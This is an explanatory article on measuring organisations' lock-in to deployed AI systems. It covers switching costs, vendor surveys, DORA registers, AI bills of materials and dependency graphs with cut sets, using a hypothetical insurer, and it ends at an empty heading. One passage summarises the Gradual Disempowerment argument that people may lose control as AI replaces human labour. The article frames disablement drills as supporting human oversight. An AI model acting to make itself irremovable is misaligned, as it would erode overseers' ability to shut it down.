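# Measuring lock-in to deployed AI systems: dependency maps, switching costs, exit tests and disablement drills

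## What lock-in means for a deployed AI system

Lock-in occurs when the cost of leaving a system keeps an organisation using it when it would otherwise stop. Economists have written about lock-in since the 1980s, often using railway gauges and typewriter keyboards as examples. It applies to artificial intelligence (AI) because companies and public bodies now use AI models in services they cannot simply suspend, such as answering customers, deciding on credit or monitoring payments for signs of crime. The organisation that uses the model in its own work, the deployer, often rents it from another company, the provider. The deployer can lose access through an outage, a contract dispute or a government order. It may also choose to stop because the model has become too expensive or people no longer trust its answers. Measuring lock-in means finding out in advance what it would take to stop using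 the model.

### Dependency, switching cost and lock-in

A dependency exists when one process, system or service needs another to work. Most dependencies are harmless. A hospital depends on the electricity grid, for example, but no one there wants to leave it. A switching cost is everything an organisation must spend or lose to leave a system, including engineers' time, retraining, overlapping contracts, mistakes while people learn, and work left undone in the meantime. Lock-in requires a dependency, a switching cost and a reason to leave.

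Suppose a deployer would gain *G* euros a year by leaving an AI system, plans *T* years ahead, and faces a one-off switching cost of *S* euros. The deployer is locked in when *G* is positive but *G* × *T* is less than *S*. If the gain is 100,000 euros a year and the switching cost is 300,000 euros, a manager who plans two years ahead will stay and one who plans five years ahead will leave. The same system locks in only the first manager, which is one way to read the statement in *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) that "lock-in is seldom absolute".

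The running example is a hypothetical insurer that handles 1,000 claims a day. Before it used AI, 50 handlers dealt with 20 claims each. Now 25 handlers deal with 40 each, with the help of a model that provider P supplies for 400,000 euros a year.

### Replacement and removal

Farrell and Klemperer, like most economists who write about lock-in, have in mind a buyer who moves from one seller to another. A buyer of AI can also stop using it. The insurer could leave provider P by replacement, where another model or provider does the same job, or by removal, where people or simpler software do the job without AI. An organisation can be fully prepared for one and completely unprepared for the other, because replacement requires a comparable model, software that can connect to it and tests that show its output is good enough, while removal requires enough people who still know how to settle a claim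 on their own.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a proposal for regulated financial firms, Shelby (2026) comes close to this distinction by sorting AI dependencies into three classes. A dependency is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could fall back on a manual process or a fixed set of rules, and "irreducible" if it has no workable fallback. Two of his illustrations, each with a supposition added, show how a firm can have one exit without the other.

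A firm may find it easy to remove an AI system but hard to replace the model behind it. Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' first questions and has built it around features that only one provider offers, but has kept a staffed contact centre that can take the whole load. The firm can switch the assistant off tomorrow, and its customers will only wait longer. But it can't afford to run the same assistant on another provider's model.

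Another firm used to screen payments with a rules engine, a program that flags transactions by fixed criteria. It replaced the engine with a machine-learning model and then scrapped the engine. If several vendors sell comparable models, the firm can switch vendors, but it can't remove AI and still screen payments. Shelby puts this dependency in his most dangerous tier because no path without AI remains.

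Both firms are stylised, and Shelby does not say how many vendors either could turn to. His scheme also blurs the point a little by placing replacement and removal on a single scale, so a critical service with either option lands in the same tier. That is reasonable for an outage at one provider, where any way of carrying on will do, but it is a poor guide to what happens if a regulator bars a whole kind of system. A firm with three interchangeable vendors and no manual process would then be as badly off as a firm with no alternative.

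*A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience*, a forum post by an independent researcher, has the same gap. It grades deployers by who can change or revoke their AI. In the lowest grade, the deployer rents a model over the internet under the provider's terms. In the middle grade, the model runs on the deployer's machines under a licence that someone else can withdraw. In the highest grade, the deployer controls the hardware, the data and the model. The post recommends routing every model call through an internal gateway, then moving the work, task by task, to models under local control. This advice covers only replacing one model with another, so an insurer that followed it could drop provider P and still have too few people who can assess a claim without AI.

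### Why lock-in stays hidden

A firm like the insurer would more likely lose the ability to work without AI through a series of reasonable decisions than through a board vote. A handler retires, and the manager doesn't hire a replacement because the work is still getting done. New staff learn the job using the model. Somebody stops updating the old manual because nobody opens it. The accounts show the fee to provider P and the wages saved, but not the lost ability to go back, so the cost of that loss appears only when the firm tries to leave.

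Shelby observes that AI often enters a firm below the level at which the firm lists its services, inside a product bought from a vendor or through a small team that builds a model into its own workflow. The people who check AI for accuracy and fairness rarely share a list of systems with the people who must keep services running. The result can be what Shelby describes as a "fictional" fallback, a way of doing the work when the AI is unavailable or not trusted that exists in a document but has no staff, no current skill and no practice behind it. In his contact centre example, the firm is safe as long as it keeps the centre fully staffed, but it is tempted to cut staff at every budget round.

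David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow". During its pilot, the insurer could easily have dropped the model but had no reason to. If it finds a reason now, it will have 25 handlers to do the work without the model, down from 50.

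Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose errors people can correct, rather than relying on prediction. His other remedies included keeping several options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) notes that later writers on responsible innovation take up the dilemma and the first remedy but undervalue the others. Collingridge was writing about whole societies, which cannot easily rehearse life without a technology they have built themselves around. A single deployer can do this more easily. An insurer, for example, could switch off its AI system in one department for an afternoon and count what goes wrong.

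The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the slow build-up of lock-in mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as more people use it, so its payoff to the next adopter rises with the number of earlier ones. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

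Puffert, in *Path dependence*, gives a version with numbers. Someone who prefers B starts with a payoff of 10 from B and 8 from A, and every ten earlier adopters of a technology add 1 to its payoff. Writing *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> for the numbers who have already chosen each technology, that person compares

- payoff from A: 8 + 0.1 × *n*<sub>A</sub>
- payoff from B: 10 + 0.1 × *n*<sub>B</sub>

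and chooses A as soon as *n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> exceeds 20. With 80 adopters of A and 50 of B, for instance, A pays 16 and B pays 15, so even those who like B better take A. People who prefer A were going to take it anyway. From then on everybody chooses A and its lead can only grow. Which technology wins depends on who happened to arrive early.

The subsidy needed to bring the next B-lover back to B also grows with A's lead, from just over 1 when A leads by 30 to more than 8 when A leads by 100. Arthur (1983) concludes in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the work, that small taxes or subsidies lose their effect once the market has locked in.

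In a variant of the model that is closer to the insurer's position, all adopters are alike. Option A is worth 10 to the first adopter, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Option B is worth only 4 at first, but its value rises by 3 with every ten adoptions. Each adopter sensibly chooses A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it instead.

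Arthur's model can be applied by analogy to a single deployer, with its departments as the adopters. Option A is to work with provider P's model, and option B is to work in some other way. Each department that chooses A adds tested instructions for the model, connected software and colleagues who can help, which make A more attractive to the next department. The analogy is limited because Arthur was modelling a market and left out things that matter for AI. In particular, he assumed that no one owns A or B, but provider P owns its model and can set a low price to win early customers.

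The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed Arthur's argument in 1995. They argued that people will not drift into A if they can foresee that B will turn out better and can coordinate. B's owner could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. If people still stay with A, they do so because moving would cost more than it is worth, which makes staying the efficient choice. Puffert replies that people lack this foresight with new and unproven products. For a deployer, the reply seems right, and it narrows the problem to foresight, because a company's board can coordinate its departments by instruction, which a market cannot do. The board doesn't know what leaving would cost, but it can find out.

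### Why it matters for safety as well as price

People usually worry about lock-in because a provider whose customers cannot leave has less reason to keep its prices down. Lock-in also matters for safety, because a regulator, a court, a government customer or the deployer's own board may at some point order an AI system to stop if it begins to make dangerous errors or someone finds a way to abuse it. The Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, shows that such orders do occur. A deployer under such an order has to leave whatever the gain *G*, so the question is whether it can bear the switching cost and the worse service that follows.

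If a deployer cannot work without its AI system, an order to switch the system off loses much of its force. A regulator who expects the order to leave thousands of claims unpaid will hesitate to give it, and the deployer will ask for exemptions and extensions, with good arguments for them. Some authorities will give the order even if it does great damage, but the threat of a shutdown deters carelessness only if people believe that someone would carry it out.

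Financial regulation offers a way to define "bear". UK regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption the firm has decided it can accept, and to stay within that limit under severe but plausible conditions. If a firm can accept two days without settling claims but would need four months to hire and train handlers, it cannot obey an immediate order to remove the AI and stay within its limit.

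AI makes such orders harder to time, because a faulty model seldom stops running. Shelby's example is a credit model that keeps scoring every application promptly while a new kind of customer makes its scores steadily less accurate. Monitoring that checks only for outages will show a healthy service. Someone then has to switch off a system that appears to work, based on statistical evidence, and the more harm losing the system would do, the easier it is to find fault with that evidence.

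The scope of the order determines whether a firm can replace the system or has to remove it. If the order bans one provider, the firm can in principle switch to another, though if many firms rely on that provider, they will all be looking for a replacement at the same time. If the order bans a type of system, or if every available model has the same flaw, the firm can only remove the system.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from single organisations to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI takes over the labour and thought, both reasons weaken. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that do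 not, and firms stop investing in human skills for tasks they expect to automate, which makes the automation harder to avoid. Companies that grow rich on AI can then spend more on shaping policy and public opinion. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, even though no machine ever seized power. The main objection is that people would notice and coordinate to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures spread from one sphere to the next, so the state and culture to which people would turn for help are themselves changing under the same influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their hold. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure how far the process has gone. But noticing helps only while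 organisations can still withdraw, and whether they can is testable, one organisation at a time.

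## What organisations report: surveys and registers

The easiest way to find out whether an organisation could leave an AI system is to ask the people who run it. Researchers can survey many firms at once, while a single firm can keep a dependency register that lists its systems, its suppliers and the services that rely on them. The accuracy of both methods depends on what people in the firm know and are willing to write down.

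### Surveys by companies that sell a remedy

The most quoted figures come from the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, published in June 2026. Between February and April 2026, IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 senior executives responsible for AI, data or technology. They worked in 16 countries or regions and 17 industries, mostly at large companies.

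Only 9% of respondents to IBM's survey claimed an "excellent understanding" of their dependencies on AI vendors, models and infrastructure. IBM (2026) announced in its press release that the other 91% do not fully understand their AI dependencies. This is not quite the same claim, because the 91% may include people who chose an answer such as "good understanding" and believe they know their dependencies well enough. IBM does not publish its questionnaire, so readers can't check which other answers were offered.

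In the same survey, 81% of executives expected a "severe or critical" impact if their primary AI vendor went down for seven days. IBM interprets this to mean that business operations would effectively halt. The executives also reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in the past two years. IBM does not give the length or cost of these disruptions, so readers cannot check the forecast against experience.

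IBM sells Sovereign Core, a product for keeping control of AI systems, and recommends it at the end of the report. That doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to examine the wording carefully, especially the claim that firms with the most control "protect 55% more" of their operating profit from disruption. IBM estimated that figure from expected downtime losses, not from firms' accounts.

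Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications and swapping the AI models behind them, ran a smaller survey between 30 January and 6 February 2026. It covered 542 American executives and decision-makers, all from organisations that already paid an AI vendor (Flanigan, 2026, *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*). Asked what would happen if their main vendor's services ended tomorrow, 6% said they could stop using them without interruption and 20% said they would lose only efficiency. Another 47% said at least one key function would stop working properly, and 27% said they relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations.

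Two thirds of the sample had already tried to move from one AI platform to another. Of those, 58% said the move had failed or had taken significantly more effort than expected. Bain & Company's *Resilience by Design* (2026) repeats the 58% figure without mentioning what Zapier sells. The bigger problem is that the figure combines firms that failed to move, which may be locked in, with firms that moved with difficulty, which are not.

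Flanigan contrasts the 58% with the 89% of respondents who believed they could change vendor within four weeks, and suggests that those who have tried to switch know it is harder than that. But if two thirds tried and 58% of them failed or found it unexpectedly hard, then 38% of the whole sample had trouble. Provided everybody answered both questions, at least 27% of the sample had trouble and still believed that four weeks would be enough. Either they learned little from the experience, or a migration that takes "significantly more effort" can still be finished within a month.

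IBM's respondents gave much longer estimates, with 56% saying that moving core AI systems and applications to another vendor would take at least six months. The samples differ, and so does the job being estimated. The hypothetical insurer might redirect its claims software from provider P's model to a rival's in a few weeks, but also moving the software, its stored data and its connections to the payment system could easily take half a year. An executive asked about switching vendors may have either job in mind, so a survey that doesn't specify which one will collect answers about both.

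These questions about switching also cover only replacement. The questions about an outage or a sudden end of service come closer to removal, but executives have to guess at the damage to answer them. Neither IBM nor Zapier reports asking when the firm last did the work without AI, or how much of it got done.

### The regulators' survey

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance and have no product to sell, have surveyed firms' use of AI four times. The latest edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), appeared on 26 October 2026. Berchem (2026) notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that participation was voluntary and that firms had until 31 July to reply.

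Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that replied used AI, compared with 75% of 118 firms in 2024. It cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two editions, and that most of the detailed findings are based on 105 full responses.

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems firms reported, and 53% of those firms rated as highly material. Firms said they relied on deep technical understanding for 77% of the systems they had built and 24% of those they had bought, if the percentages in the law firm's summary refer to systems. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, Legal 500 reports 81% reliance on the vendor's assurances and the contract. So firms know least about the systems they would have to negotiate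 with a supplier to leave.

Lewis Silkin also reports that firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested exit plans. Asking about testing is more useful than asking about confidence in general, because a firm either has tested its plan or has not. Shares of systems need more careful interpretation, because the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of the highly material ones. The survey's findings about the "most important systems" therefore largely describe ten firms.

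### What goes into a DORA register

In a register, an organisation answers specific questions about each supplier instead of one general question. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a "register of information" on their contracts for information and communication technology. Shelby points out that this includes AI systems that support a financial service, so the insurer's contract with provider P belongs in the register.

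The European Commission has prescribed a common template made up of linked tables. The firm first identifies the contract, the supplier and the business function that the service supports. It then lists the subcontractors behind important services and ranks them by their place in the supply chain. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm also assesses how hard the supplier would be to leave. For the insurer, the main fields might look like this (the entries are invented, and the wording of the fields is simplified):

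| Field | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Function supported | Claims settlement, critical or important |
| Target time for recovery | 48 hours |
| Supplier and service | Provider P, AI model reached over the internet |
| Annual cost | 400,000 euros |
| Notice the supplier must give | 90 days |
| Subcontractor | Cloud company C |
| Level of reliance | Full |
| Substitutability of the supplier | Highly complex |
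| Reason | Difficulty of migration |
| Exit plan exists | Yes |
| Bringing the service in-house | Difficult |
| Effect of discontinuing the service | High |
| Alternative supplier identified | Yes, provider Q |

Substitutability, or how easily the service could continue without provider P, has four grades, from easily substitutable to not substitutable. A firm that picks either of the two worst grades must give a reason. This improves on a survey because an employee who has to choose between "no real alternative" and "difficult to migrate" must at least look for an alternative, and whoever fills in the register next year can see that choice. Supervisors also benefit because they can combine the registers of many firms. Shelby observes that firms building on the same few models share a dependency that none of them can see alone.

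But no field in the table covers removing the technology, the half of the problem that worries a safety regulator most. Substitutability and provider Q both concern replacement, and bringing the service in-house would mean still using the technology. The closest field is the effect of discontinuing the service, but "high" gives little detail. Without the model, the insurer's remaining handlers could settle only half of the 1,000 claims that arrive each day, even at their old pace, so 1,000 claims would be waiting after two days. The insurer could easily calculate this backlog, but the form has no field for it.

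The field recording whether an exit plan exists has a similar weakness. DORA also requires firms to test their exit plans, but a firm can answer "yes" in this field even if nobody has looked at the plan since it was written.

The assessment also depends on the insurer's earlier decision to class the model as support for a critical function. If it had classed the model as a convenience for handlers, it could have left the fields on substitutability and exit blank. That classification may be fair during a pilot but becomes wrong as handlers leave, so someone has to notice the change and update the register.

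### AI bills of materials

A DORA register is organised around contracts, so it shows that the insurer buys a service from provider P but may not show which model the service uses. An AI bill of materials provides that information. It is a machine-readable list of an AI system's parts, based on the parts list of a manufactured product.

Two formats are in wide use. SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, gained an AI profile in version 3.0 in 2024. The profile has fields for a model's type, training, known limitations and measured performance, and can link the model to the datasets used to develop it. CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, has had a machine-learning version called ML-BOM since 2023. It lists a model as a component of a product, alongside software libraries and outside services, and attaches a "model card" describing the model's task, inputs, outputs and intended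 uses.

Suppose provider P announces that it will retire one version of its model in 90 days. The insurer finds its contract with P in the register. A search of its bills of materials might also show that the fraud checker it bought from vendor V runs on the same version. The insurer would then know that it has two systems to move and that V must move one of them. If V is itself looking for a new model, an exit plan that relies on help from V's engineers is at risk.

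A bill of materials is only as complete as the supplier makes it, and much of the AI information is optional. It also goes out of date if a provider changes a hosted model without changing its name. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a group chaired by officials of the Bank of England and the FCA, record that firms may have little visibility of a model's design or update schedule, and that vendors often make changes at short notice. Even a perfect bill of materials would describe only the product, not whether claims handling would stop without it or whether staff still know how to do the work by hand.

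### What people leave out

Employees can list only the AI they know about. If a vendor adds a model to software an organisation already uses, the contract's name and price may stay the same, so nobody reviews it. Departments also buy AI for themselves. According to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*, 73% of IBM's respondents described their use of several AI vendors as intentional, yet 69% attributed it to independent decisions by business units, so many must have given both answers. An executive who remembers separate purchases as a strategy is a poor source for a complete list.

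A register built from contracts will miss the AI tools that employees bring in themselves. Microsoft and LinkedIn's *AI at Work Is Here. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2024) surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries and found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft sells AI for offices, and not all of these tools are forbidden. Still, an insurance handler who pastes claims into a personal chatbot account has created a dependency with no contract. If the insurer then blocks the site, it may find that its "manual" fallback was partly automated.

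In *Focus on AI in central government*, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) compared a register with a separate count, which is rarely done. It asked 70 government organisations what AI they used or were trying out, and they named 433 systems. Only 5% of these appeared in the government's public algorithm register. Registration was not yet a legal duty, so the gap does not show that anyone broke the rules. The auditors relied on self-report and did not search networks for AI, so their count probably misses systems too. Tracing code and logs can find some of these.

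Fallbacks have the opposite problem, since people list ones that don't work. Among Zapier's respondents, 42% said they kept contingency plans for price changes, contract changes or outages, but Flanigan does not report how many had tried them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options and to understand their reliance on a single model. A firm can appear to maintain a fallback by listing what Shelby calls a "fictional" one, such as "handlers will process claims manually".

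### How early the warning comes

A firm can get a warning from its register by comparing successive versions. The substitutability of provider P may change from "medium" to "highly complex", or the entry may no longer list an alternative supplier. To cover removal of the model, the insurer could add fields for the number of people who can settle claims without it and the date on which they last did so. These fields would take little effort to fill in.

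The warning still comes late, because firms review registers on a schedule or when a contract changes, not when an employee retires. Suppose the insurer wants to be able to settle at least 800 claims a day by hand, which takes 40 handlers. It starts with 50 and loses one a month. At a review after ten months, reviewers find exactly 40 and raise no alarm. A month later the insurer is below its minimum, but the next annual review is still eleven months away. By then 28 handlers remain, enough for 560 claims a day, and replacing the missing twelve would take about four months of hiring and training.

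## Tracing dependencies in code, logs and workflows

A register lists only what somebody remembered to record, but software that calls an AI model also leaves evidence in code, stored passwords, network logs and invoices. A deployer can assemble this evidence into a dependency graph, a map of which services, systems, people and suppliers depend on which others. It can then use the graph to work out what would stop if one of them disappeared.

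### Choosing the services that matter

The search should start from the services that customers or regulators would miss, such as paying claims, rather than from a list of AI tools. Tracing what each service requires may uncover AI that nobody had listed. In the mapping step that Shelby proposes, the firm starts from each important service and looks for AI it built, AI inside products it bought and AI it reaches over the internet.

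The hypothetical insurer picks three services: paying claims, drafting letters to customers and screening claims for fraud. It also has to decide how long each service can be interrupted before it counts as stopped. This impact tolerance might be two days for paying claims, while customers can probably wait two weeks for a letter.

### Code and credentials

Programs usually reach a model through a software library or a web address, and both leave recognisable text in the code. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) searched public code for the functions that load models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. It then used static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to exclude projects that import the library but never call a model, leaving 28,065 projects. To identify the model, it traced values through the code. For example, if one line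 stores a model's name in a variable and a later line passes that variable to the call, the program uses that model.

The licence study discarded projects whose model it could not identify. That was reasonable for its purpose, but the insurer should keep such projects and mark the model as unknown, because a program that reads its model's name from a settings file still depends on a model.

Documentation is a poor substitute for scanning the code. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects built on pre-trained models and found that only 21.2% documented those models outside the code. More than half of the projects used several models. In those projects, 37% of the dependencies were interchangeable, meaning one model could replace another, and 23% were complementary, meaning each model did a different job. The study covers models that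 developers download and run, so its percentages may not hold for models rented from a provider.

A rented model also requires a key, a long password that identifies the paying account. Firms often keep their keys in a central store that records which program uses each one. If the insurer's store contains a key for provider P that doesn't match any program found by the code scan, the scan has probably missed one. Both searches will miss a key that an employee has pasted into a spreadsheet or a script on a laptop.

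Scanning code has one main advantage, which is that it finds calls that run only once a year. But it also finds calls that no longer run, and it can't be used on purchased software if the vendor withholds the source code.

### Gateway, network and billing logs

If the insurer routes its model calls through an internal gateway, the gateway's log records the program, model, time and size of each call. The log omits calls that bypass the gateway, which are the ones the insurer most needs to find.

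Network logs cover more, because they record which machine connected to which address, whatever software it was running. If vendor V's fraud checker runs on the insurer's own servers, the firewall log will show its connections to provider P, even if V never mentioned P. But if the checker runs on V's servers, the log will show only a connection to V, and the insurer will have to ask V which other services the checker uses.

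Engineers can also record connections from inside the operating system. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) reports a test of eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs in the operating system's core. From three minutes of traffic, the researchers recovered all 20 services in a test system and 32 connections between them, without reading any configuration. But they had built the test system themselves and sent traffic to its services at a steady rate. They acknowledge they have no evidence about rarely used connections.

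Invoices and card statements reveal AI that departments bought on their own. They give a date and an amount but don't show which work relies on the purchase. Free tools don't appear in these records, and models bundled into the price of other software aren't listed separately.

### Following a single request

The insurer's logs record that the mail software called provider P at 9:14, but not which claim the call concerned or what happened to that claim afterwards. Distributed tracing fills this gap by attaching a number to each request and passing that number along with the work. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google did this across nearly all of its systems.

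Dapper records each piece of work as a "span". A span carries the number of the whole request, its own number and the number of its parent, the span that caused it. For example, when a claim letter reaches the insurer, the first span, "register letter", has no parent. It is the parent of "sort mail", which is the parent of "call model at P". Together, the spans form a tree that shows all the work the letter caused.

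An engineer can combine many such trees into one graph by drawing an arrow from each parent's service to its child's service and merging the duplicates. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) did this for a demonstration application and obtained a graph of 16 services. It used traces rather than documentation because documents may leave out retries, fallbacks and background jobs.

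The direction of the arrows needs checking, however. A trace records which program called which. The caller usually depends on the program it calls, but may not when it is handing work on. At the insurer, mail sorting places each claim in a queue and claims payment picks it up. The trace records sorting as the parent, so the arrow runs from sorting to payment. But payment depends on sorting, because there are no claims to pay until the mail is sorted. Somebody who understands the work has to reverse that arrow. The 2025 study marked links that pass through a message queue, which helps identify the arrows to check.

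OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for tracing data, provides a common format for recording AI calls. According to its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span, or record of a call, should include the provider, the model requested, the model that answered, the server's address and the number of tokens (the word fragments by which providers usually bill). If the two model names differ, the provider may have redirected the call to another version.

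The tracing software infers the provider's name and may get it wrong. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a call that looks like one to OpenAI may go to another company. The server's address may help identify the actual provider. Because prompts and answers can contain personal data, the record includes them only if the deployer chooses. The conventions still have the status "Development", so the fields may change.

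A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, covers AI agents, which plan their own steps and choose tools as they go. Tracing matters even more for agents because nobody can tell from the code alone which available tools an agent will use on a given claim.

Tracing every request can slow a system down. In tests on one of Google's web search clusters, it raised the average response time by 16.3%, while tracing one request in 1,024 had no measurable effect. The smaller sample is enough for a busy service, but at the insurer it would catch only about one claim a day. If a path carries *k* requests and the sampling rate is *s*, the chance of missing the path is (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If five claims take a path each day, it carries 150 claims in 30 days, and an insurer tracing one in 1,024 would have an 86% chance of never seeing it. Sigelman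 and colleagues note that services with little traffic can trace every request, and the insurer should do that.

Even then, the number may get lost on the way, for example when a queue passes on a claim without it. The customer still gets paid and nobody notices a fault, but the next call looks like a new request with no origin. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 673 of 1,133 services on a major video platform had at least one such break in July 2025. Most of the team work at TikTok.

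A call can lack an origin even when no number was lost. Of 1,088 such calls that Dang and colleagues inspected, only 15.6% had lost their connection to a user's request. More than half were legitimate, such as those from routine background work. Repairing a break by hand took a median of 90 minutes, not counting review, so the team built an automated repair tool. Over 112 days, the share of broken calls fell from 20.12% to 8.55%. An insurer without such a tool is likely to have gaps in its graph. If its mail queue drops the numbers, the graph will connect mail sorting to provider P but show claims payment as unconnected, which will make claims payment look safe.

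### The steps that no log shows

Much of the work on a claim happens between people. Process mining reconstructs part of it from the time-stamped records that business systems already keep. The software uses each claim's number, recorded steps and their times to trace the claim's route. If 900 of a day's 1,000 claims go straight from sorting to assessment to payment and 100 return from assessment to sorting, an analyst can see the loop and ask the handlers about it.

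The records show that a handler assessed a claim at 11:20, but not how. The handler may have looked up a medical term in a chatbot or phoned the one colleague who remembers the old policy wordings. To find such steps, an interviewer has to go through a recent claim with the handler. Asking about an actual claim works better than asking about the procedure, because people tend to describe the procedure as it ought to be. The interviewer should also ask what the handler would do if each tool were unavailable. The answers are only self-reports, but they can add people to the graph, which a software scan can't do.

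### From arrows to cut sets

Formally, a dependency graph consists of a set of nodes *N* and a set of arrows *E*, where an arrow from *x* to *y* means that *x* needs *y*. Let *s*(*x*) be 1 if node *x* is sound in itself and 0 if it has failed, and let *W*(*x*) be 1 if it actually works. For a node that needs *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*k*</sub>, there are two basic rules:

- needs all of them: *W*(*x*) = min(*s*(*x*), *W*(*y*<sub>1</sub>), …, *W*(*y*<sub>*k*</sub>))
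- needs any of them: *W*(*x*) = min(*s*(*x*), max(*W*(*y*<sub>1</sub>), …, *W*(*y*<sub>*k*</sub>)))

The "all of" rule applies to complementary models and the "any of" rule to interchangeable ones. For more complicated cases, *Availability Analysis of Redundant and Replicated Cloud Services with Bayesian Networks* (2023) gives each component a fault tree, which is a diagram of logic gates showing how failures in the things the component relies on cause it to fail.

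A node *y* is reachable from *x* if a chain of arrows leads from *x* to *y*. The insurer follows the arrows backwards from provider P to list every service that losing P could affect. The list is quick to produce but too long, because it includes services that have an alternative.

Minimal cut sets take the alternatives into account. A cut set is a set of failures that together stop a service, and it is minimal if the service would survive once any one of those failures was taken away. An analyst can find these sets by working up from the suppliers:

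1. Every node that can fail on its own contributes a cut set containing only itself.
2. A node that needs all of several others inherits every one of their cut sets.
3. For a node that needs any of several others, the analyst picks one cut set from each alternative and merges them, and repeats this for every possible combination.
4. The analyst deletes any set that contains a smaller cut set.

The number of combinations to check grows quickly. Five alternatives with four cut sets each produce 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 combinations. A large firm might therefore search only for sets of one or two failures, which are probably the most important to know about.

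### The insurer's graph

Once it has put the evidence together, the insurer's graph looks like this:

- Claims payment needs mail sorting, which needs provider P.
- Letter drafting needs provider P or provider Q.
- Fraud screening needs vendor V's product, which secretly calls provider P.
- Providers P and Q both need cloud company C.

Letter drafting is the only service that can use either of two components, P or Q. P stops working if it or C fails, so its cut sets are {P} and {C}. Those of Q are {Q} and {C}. Merging each cut set of P with each cut set of Q gives {P, Q}, {P, C}, {C, Q} and {C}. Both {P, C} and {C, Q} contain {C}, so the analyst deletes them, which leaves {P, Q} and {C}. The table gives the results for all three services, excluding failures of the insurer's own software.

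| Service | Minimal cut sets | Stops without P, judging by the register | Stops without P, judging by the graph | Stops without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims payment | {P}, {C} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Letter drafting | {P, Q}, {C} | No | No | Yes |
| Fraud screening | {V}, {P}, {C} | No | Yes | Yes |

The graph shows that losing P would stop two of the insurer's three services. From its register, the insurer would expect only one to stop, because the register lists fraud screening under V's contract and does not mention P. Counting every service with a path to P would give three, including letter drafting, which has an arrow to P but can carry on with Q.

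Losing C stops everything, including the service for which the insurer had arranged a second provider. The register lists C as a subcontractor of P, but the insurer does not consider letters critical and never filled in Q's subcontractors. Traces won't reveal them either, since a trace normally ends where the request enters the provider's systems. The insurer might notice in its network logs that P and Q both use addresses belonging to C, and then ask Q to confirm it. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) warned of this pattern. A company buys the same service from A and B to be safe, but both rely on C, and the company doesn't find out because the business relationships are confidential.

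The graph needs separate nodes for the provider and for each account, because the insurer can lose its account while the provider keeps running. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) mentions Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form. If provider P suspended the insurer's account in the same way, mail sorting would stop, and so would claims payment, which depends on it. No other service would stop, because fraud screening runs through vendor V's own account with P and letter drafting would move to Q.

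The method for finding cut sets assumes that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, but real systems contain such loops. Suppose the engineers who restart the gateway must log in through a help desk, and the help desk relies on an AI assistant reached through the same gateway. Nobody notices the problem while everything is running, but after an outage neither the gateway nor the help desk can start. An analyst can find such loops by assuming that everything is off and then switching on only the nodes whose needs are already met. *AID* (2021), a study of dependencies in large cloud systems, reports broadly similar recovery problems, with unsuitable dependencies slowing recovery in three of five dependency-related outages.

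### Shelby's matrix

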